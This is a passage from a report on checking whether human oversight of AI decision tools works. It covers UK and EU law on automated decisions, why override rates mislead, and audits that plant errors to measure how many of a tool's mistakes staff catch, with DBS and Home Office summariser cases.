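The class can follow the format in *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?*, which took an hour to teach groups of up to 20 medical students to draw frequency trees. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, also recommends that staff make an independent assessment first, practice with deliberately wrong advice, and pause whenever the AI conflicts with the bedside findings. The trials described here did not test these measures together.

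If a child-protection office's score predicts foster care within two years, the reports its staff practice on must be at least two years old, so that the outcomes are known. The trainer should also remember that the office knows much less about families it never visited.

Either workplace can test the plan cheaply by training a randomly chosen half of its staff first. A month after that half finishes the course, and before the other half starts, everyone uses the tool to judge the same 20 past cases. With 20 people in each half, and individual scores that typically vary by about 12 points, the comparison would usually detect an improvement of 11 percentage points or more. A smaller improvement could still be worth having, but detecting it would require staff from several wards.

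## Checking that human oversight has an effect

A caseworker who reviews every score may correct the model's mistakes, add new ones or change nothing. UK and EU law call for people to take part in important decisions, but neither specifies what share of the model's mistakes they must catch. An organisation can measure that share itself, but the usual measure, how often staff override the model, is a poor guide to it.

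### What UK law asks

Under the new Article 22A of the UK GDPR, the country's main data-protection law, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". According to Leiu (2026), in *Automated decision-making*, the new rules took effect on 5 February 2026. They cover significant decisions, those that change someone's legal rights or affect them about as seriously, such as refusing a benefit or rejecting a job applicant.

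The old law prohibited solely automated decisions of this kind except under specific conditions. The new law mostly allows them, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records, but the organisation must tell people about the decision and let them respond to it, ask for a human to step in, and contest the result. An employer can therefore either involve a person in every decision or automate decisions fully with these safeguards in place.

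The regulator's draft guidance, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), explains what counts as meaningful human involvement. The reviewer must look at the decision while it can still change, have the authority to change it, understand how the system works and where it fails, and consider the relevant facts about the person. They must do this for every decision, because spot checks would leave the unchecked decisions with no human involvement. Designing the system or entering the data doesn't count.

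A reviewer can agree with the system and still meet the standard. In one of the ICO's examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee who has often been late, and an HR manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement. It also tells organisations to keep a record of what the reviewer did.

The guidance is not final. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and the ICO's *Technology* page lists the final version for winter 2026. In a report on online advertising dated 13 November 2026, the ICO still described its work on automated decisions, including a statutory code of practice, as forthcoming.

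### What the regulator found at employers

The ICO published the draft alongside a report on recruitment. It had spoken to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. Most of them thought their software only supported decisions, because a hiring manager looked at the scores and selected candidates for the next stage. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* concludes that, in practice, they were using it to make solely automated decisions.

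Managers read the best-scoring candidates' answers properly but were unlikely to look at those of the lowest-scoring candidates. In the ICO's case study, a manager is trained to review everyone, but reads the "green" candidates, looks at some of the "amber" ones and only glances at the "red" ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, although a person entered them. Applicants for the same job can therefore have different legal rights, depending on whether the manager read their applications.

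The ICO wrote to 16 organisations that were probably making automated decisions about candidates, and its *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026) reports that they have committed to act on its recommendations. The report's findings came from employers who agreed to talk, so they can't show how common it is for organisations to misjudge the human involvement in their decisions. But they cast doubt on what organisations report about themselves. In a government survey cited in the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), 84% of organisations using AI said they check its outputs, and 67% reported significant checking. Only 1% of UK businesses handling digital personal data reported making any automated decisions in 2024. In its assessment, the ICO attributes this low figure partly to the human involvement that many systems retain. If other organisations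 misjudge that involvement as these recruiters did, the true figure is higher.

Reading 10,000 applications properly, at three minutes each, takes 500 hours, or about 13 weeks of one person's time. An employer who can't spare that time would do better to admit that the software rejects people, and provide the safeguards, than to have a manager approve thousands of red scores without reading the applications.

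### What EU law asks

In the EU, Article 22 of the original GDPR still restricts solely automated decisions. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine for Uber to that article.

The EU's AI Act adds rules for "high-risk" systems, which include software for sorting job applicants. Article 14 requires the companies that make these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, decide not to use it, override it, and stop it. The design must also help that person stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output without thinking. Article 26 requires organisations using a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

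Neither article applies yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

A broader duty on AI literacy, in Article 4, has applied since February 2025. As first enacted, it required any organisation using AI, whatever the risk level, to take measures to give its staff a sufficient understanding of it. When the European Commission proposed the amendment in November 2025, it suggested turning this into a duty on governments to encourage such training. Many published summaries describe the original Article 4, so an employer should check the amended text. The training requirement in Article 26 is separate and starts with the other high-risk duties.

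Being aware of automation bias may not be enough to prevent it. The physicians in Pakistan who were trained in AI still did worse when some of the AI's advice was wrong. A company could show users a prominent warning about overreliance, and they could still miss most of the system's mistakes.

### Why an override rate proves little

Suppose a model makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 100 of them wrong. Two teams review its decisions, and each overrides 50.

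| | Model alone | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Model's errors corrected | 0 | 40 | 5 |
| Right answers spoiled | 0 | 10 | 45 |
| Errors left | 100 | 70 | 140 |

Both teams override 5% of the model's answers, but Team A's overrides remove 30 errors and Team B's add 40. Team B could have done as well by choosing its 50 cases at random. One in ten of the model's answers is wrong, so 50 random overrides would correct about 5 errors and replace about 45 right answers with wrong ones, adding about 40 errors overall.

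A target for overrides would encourage staff to override outputs without good reason. A team that falls short at the end of the month can make up the number by overriding cases picked at random, and every ten of those overrides would add about eight errors.

A very low rate is also ambiguous, because the team might not be doing its job or the model might be right nearly every time. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes the regulator's early view that if reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated. On that view, a low rate is a reason to look at how the reviewers work, but doesn't by itself show whether they are assessing the output.

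Whether overrides help also depends on how serious each mistake is. If all mistakes are equally bad, overrides reduce harm when more than half of them are right. On the invented ward, however, missing a patient who deteriorates is as bad as doing 10 extra reviews. Suppose all of Team B's overrides were reviews of patients the model had called stable. The team would have done 50 extra reviews to find 5 deteriorating patients, so the benefit would equal the burden.

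Team B might well satisfy the ICO. Its members have the authority to change decisions and use it, and they may have read every file. The legal test is whether a person took a real part in each decision, and a person can do that and still make the results worse.

### Running the audit

An audit needs to find out what staff would have decided without the model, because how often they agree with it doesn't show this. Suppose two recruiters each end up agreeing with a model on 95 of 100 applications. One had reached the same answer on 93 before seeing the score. The other had done so on only 60 and switched to the model's answer on 35 more. An auditor can measure this difference by having the software hide the score until the recruiter enters an initial decision. Doing this for a random one in ten cases would be enough for an audit and would add little work.

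Researchers mostly measure reliance this way. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 papers that tested whether people followed AI advice when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong. It excluded studies that only counted how often people agreed with the AI or changed their minds. Twenty of the 22 used a design with more than one step, in which people typically answer, see the advice and answer again. But 20 of the papers also used novices, so the method has had little testing on experienced staff. Staff who have to commit to an answer may also defend it afterwards, as the veterinary radiologists seemed to do, so the audited cases may differ somewhat from the rest.

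The audit should then look at cases where staff and the model agreed. In the example above, Team A agreed with the model on 950 cases, and 60 of those answers were wrong. A manager who reviewed only the overrides would find the 10 spoiled answers but miss these 60 errors. To estimate how common such errors are, a colleague who has not seen the score or the decision can judge a random sample of these cases from the original records. If 6 of 100 sampled cases are wrong, the true share is plausibly between 3% and 12%. With 19 wrong out of 300, the range narrows to about 4% to 10%.

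For a recruiter, the sample has to include rejected candidates with low scores. Reviewing the sample measures how many good applicants the process loses, but it doesn't give candidates outside the sample the human review that the ICO asks for.

The colleague may make mistakes too, and for many decisions nobody ever learns the right answer. An auditor can avoid both problems by planting errors. The auditor takes past cases with known answers, gives some of them a wrong output, and counts how often staff notice. If staff catch 24 of 30 planted errors, the catch rate is 80%, with a 95% range of about 63% to 90%. That range is narrow enough to rule out a team that accepts every output, but too wide to tell a good team from a mediocre one.

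A high catch rate means little on its own, because someone who rejected every output would catch all 30 wrong ones. The auditor should therefore include cases where the output is right. Suppose staff reject 24 of the 30 wrong outputs and 12 of 120 right ones. At the same rates, they would correct 80 of the model's 100 errors in the 1,000 decisions above, but wrongly overturn 90 of its 900 right answers. That leaves 110 errors, more than the model makes alone. If staff catch 80% of wrong outputs, they have to reject fewer than about 9% of right ones for their review to do more good than harm, assuming all mistakes are equally serious.

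The errors an auditor plants should resemble the model's real ones. If the auditor changes scores at random, many of the errors will be absurd and easy to spot. The model's own past mistakes work better, and the auditor can include more of the kinds that do the most harm.

How often errors appear also affects what share of them staff catch. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for particular objects. They missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. A test session in which a fifth of the outputs are wrong will probably make staff look more careful than they are on an ordinary day, when errors are rarer.

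Time per case is the easiest measure to collect because most software already logs it. It is best at showing that a review did not happen. If an applicant's answers take three minutes to read and a recruiter spends four seconds on each red candidate, the recruiter did not read the answers. Spending three minutes doesn't prove that the recruiter read them, since the recruiter might have been doing something else. The auditor should look at the times separately for high, medium and low scores, because an average across all candidates would hide the pattern the ICO found.

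Finally, the organisation can randomly give staff different versions of the display, such as one with reasons and one without, and compare the results. This measures the behavioural value described earlier, which is the difference a display makes to actual decisions. Detecting a rise in the catch rate from 60% to 80% takes about 80 planted errors for each version, and more if a few people judge most of them. An organisation that can plant only 30 is better off using them to check whether its oversight works at all.

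Different results may call for different remedies. If staff judge a case correctly at first but change their minds when they see the score, showing the score later might help. If their first judgments are wrong as often as the model's outputs, they need training in the job itself or better information about the case. If they reject right and wrong outputs equally often, they could be missing one of the skills listed in the chapter on training, such as naming facts the model doesn't have.

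### Planting errors in live work

The most realistic test mixes fake cases into staff's normal work without telling them which are fake. Airports have long tested security screeners this way. Software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage, then shows the screener that the weapon was fake as soon as they respond. Missing a fake weapon endangers nobody, and the screener can look at the bag again.

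A hospital can't copy this by changing the scores of real patients. If it hid the alert for someone who was deteriorating, a nurse might not come in time, and no improvement in the audit would justify that. Adding a false alert for a stable patient would take a nurse away from other patients for ten minutes. It would also teach staff, who already get mostly false alerts, that alerts are sometimes made up.

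Testing staff on past cases in a separate session is the safer choice on a ward. Staff will know they are taking a test and will probably try harder, so the result is closer to their best performance than to their usual one. A poor result is still informative, because nurses who miss half the errors when they are looking for them are unlikely to do better at the end of a night shift.

Offices can run live tests more easily, because a fake file can look real without anyone being there in person. A recruitment team could receive an invented application with a wrong score, and a benefits office could receive a closed case with new names. The software must stop the case before it leads to a letter, a payment or a rejection. Someone also has to track every fake case, because any that get into the real records could affect the statistics or the next version of the model.

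Reviewing planted fake reports delays work on real ones. Teams in Douglas County spent about 12 minutes on each report, so 30 fake reports would take six hours of meetings. That may be acceptable if spread over several months, but not in a week when the team is behind.

The organisation should tell staff beforehand that it plants errors, though not necessarily when, and should give them the answer soon after each one. This is fairer to staff and gives them the feedback that seems to help people learn when to trust a model. Managers should not use individual results for discipline. The ICO advised in 2019 that reviewers need to be confident they will not suffer for overriding a system, and a caseworker who fears a bad mark for missing a planted error may start overriding everything that looks odd. Managers can also learn almost nothing about one person from thirty errors spread over a team,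 because that person might see only two of them.

### The case against relying on oversight

In 2022, Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee these algorithms. Green argued that most people can't provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies can make things worse by making flawed tools seem acceptable.

On this account, an agency buys a tool that makes serious mistakes, and critics object. The agency replies that the tool only advises and a person makes every decision. The reply sounds reassuring, so the agency can keep the tool without fixing it or showing that it works. When the tool contributes to a bad decision, the blame falls on the caseworker who accepted its advice, although the agency chose the tool and the vendor built it.

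Green proposed that before an agency puts an algorithm into use, it should have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public could then review the agency's case. Green did not propose removing people from decisions.

Some financial regulators have similar doubts. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, consider retaining overall accountability more important than keeping a human in the loop. Human involvement is common in the industry. In a 2024 Bank of England survey cited by the ICO, 55% of financial firms' uses of AI involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous.

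The evidence on whether people can oversee a model is more mixed than Green's first claim suggests. Most of the bail judges made things worse by overriding the model, but the Allegheny County hotline workers, who could hear the allegation, usually investigated families whose scores were wrongly low. People seem more likely to oversee a model well when they have information it lacks, so requiring oversight everywhere will help in some places and do nothing in others.

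Even when a senior person is accountable for a model, the organisation still has to check what happens in each case. A bank director who answers for a lending model has to know whether staff catch its mistakes, and the bank's reporting lines don't show that. The director's responsibility does give the bank a reason to pay for an audit, which a junior reviewer could not arrange.

Another reason to keep a person involved is that people sometimes have unusual circumstances to explain. UK law now partly covers this by letting people ask for human intervention after an automated decision. But this helps only applicants who realise that software rejected them and have the energy to complain, and many who have just lost out on one job will apply for another instead.

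Green's second claim is harder to answer. An audit can show that caseworkers catch 80% of a tool's errors, but not that the agency should use the tool. If a score predicts which families the authorities will investigate rather than which children are in danger, staff could oversee it perfectly and still be looking for the wrong thing. A good audit result could even become another way to reassure critics. The agency should therefore publish the tool's error rate beside the catch rate, so outsiders can see how much staff have to correct.

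### The barring service's case summaries

The UK's Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS) keeps the lists of people who may not work with children or vulnerable adults, which name almost 110,000 people. In October 2026 the DBS published a transparency record for a tool that summarises new referrals. *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes the record at length.

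The tool summarises the documents in a referral, with a citation for each point. The summary is added to the file when a caseworker first opens it. About 16 caseworkers use the tool for the first look at each case, and they receive around 1,200 cases a month. During this first look, according to the DBS guide to referrals, the service considers whether there is evidence that the person has harmed someone or may do so, and whether they work, have worked or might work in a role that the law covers.

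The DBS wrote that the tool "does not replace human judgement, review or decisions", the kind of assurance that worries Green. But the record also lists overreliance as a risk. The planned remedies are training, guidance, a mandatory review of the source documents, management oversight and quality checks. Illingworth objects that these mostly consist of telling people to rely on the tool less.

An override rate would be useless here because the summary contains no recommendation to override. The main danger is that the summary leaves something out. The software checks that each statement follows from the passages it retrieved, but Illingworth points out that a summary can pass that check and still omit an important page. Every citation would work, so the caseworker would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

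The workload leaves caseworkers time to read the files. Each caseworker gets about 75 cases a month, or three to four a day, which allows about two hours per case if they do nothing else. At two minutes a page, that is enough to read 60 pages. The DBS limited its early test cases to 60 pages each, so some real files may be longer, and caseworkers are most tempted to rely on a summary for those.

After those early tests on 15 redacted cases, the DBS tried the tool on about 140 real ones. It has not published an accuracy figure. Even if none of the 140 summaries left out anything important, the true rate of such omissions could be as high as about 2%, or 25 cases a month.

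The Home Office, which decides asylum claims, has checked more of its own AI summaries. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that 45 of 203 checked summaries failed. If the sample was random, the true failure rate is probably between 17% and 28%. The campaign group Open Rights Group complains in *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (October 2026) that officials checked only 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July. Checking so few will miss most of the errors, but a few hundred random cases are enough to estimate how common errors are. Neither the failure rate nor the share checked shows whether the officials deciding the claims noticed the failures.

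To test whether caseworkers notice when a summary omits an important fact, the DBS could take 30 closed cases in which one fact clearly mattered, such as an earlier complaint on page 48. It would delete that fact from the summary but not from the documents, change the names, block any further action, and put the cases in the normal queue. At two hours per case, the test would take about four hours of each caseworker's time. Over three months, the 30 cases would make up less than 1% of the team's cases, so staff would have little reason to expect one. The DBS should also include some closed cases with complete summaries, to show whether staff pass on cases that don't need to be passed on.

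The software could hold back the summary in a random tenth of real cases, about 120 a month, until the caseworker had read the documents and recorded a view. A second caseworker would then read a sample of these files and a sample of files handled in the usual way, without seeing the summary or the decision. The samples would need to include cases that stopped at this stage. Cases that go forward get another look, but probably nobody will reopen a case that was closed because the summary missed a page.

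The DBS can log which pages caseworkers open to check whether they follow its rule about reading the source documents. It could also test a summary that ends with a list of the pages it did not cite. A caseworker with 20 minutes left could use the list to find the pages most likely to contain something the summary omitted.

Suppose the summaries omit an important fact in 2% of cases and caseworkers catch 24 of the 30 planted omissions. About five cases a month would then go through without the fact, or from two to nine given the uncertainty in the catch rate. Caseworkers also overlook things in long files when they use no software, so the DBS would need the results from the cases with no summary to know whether five is more than before.
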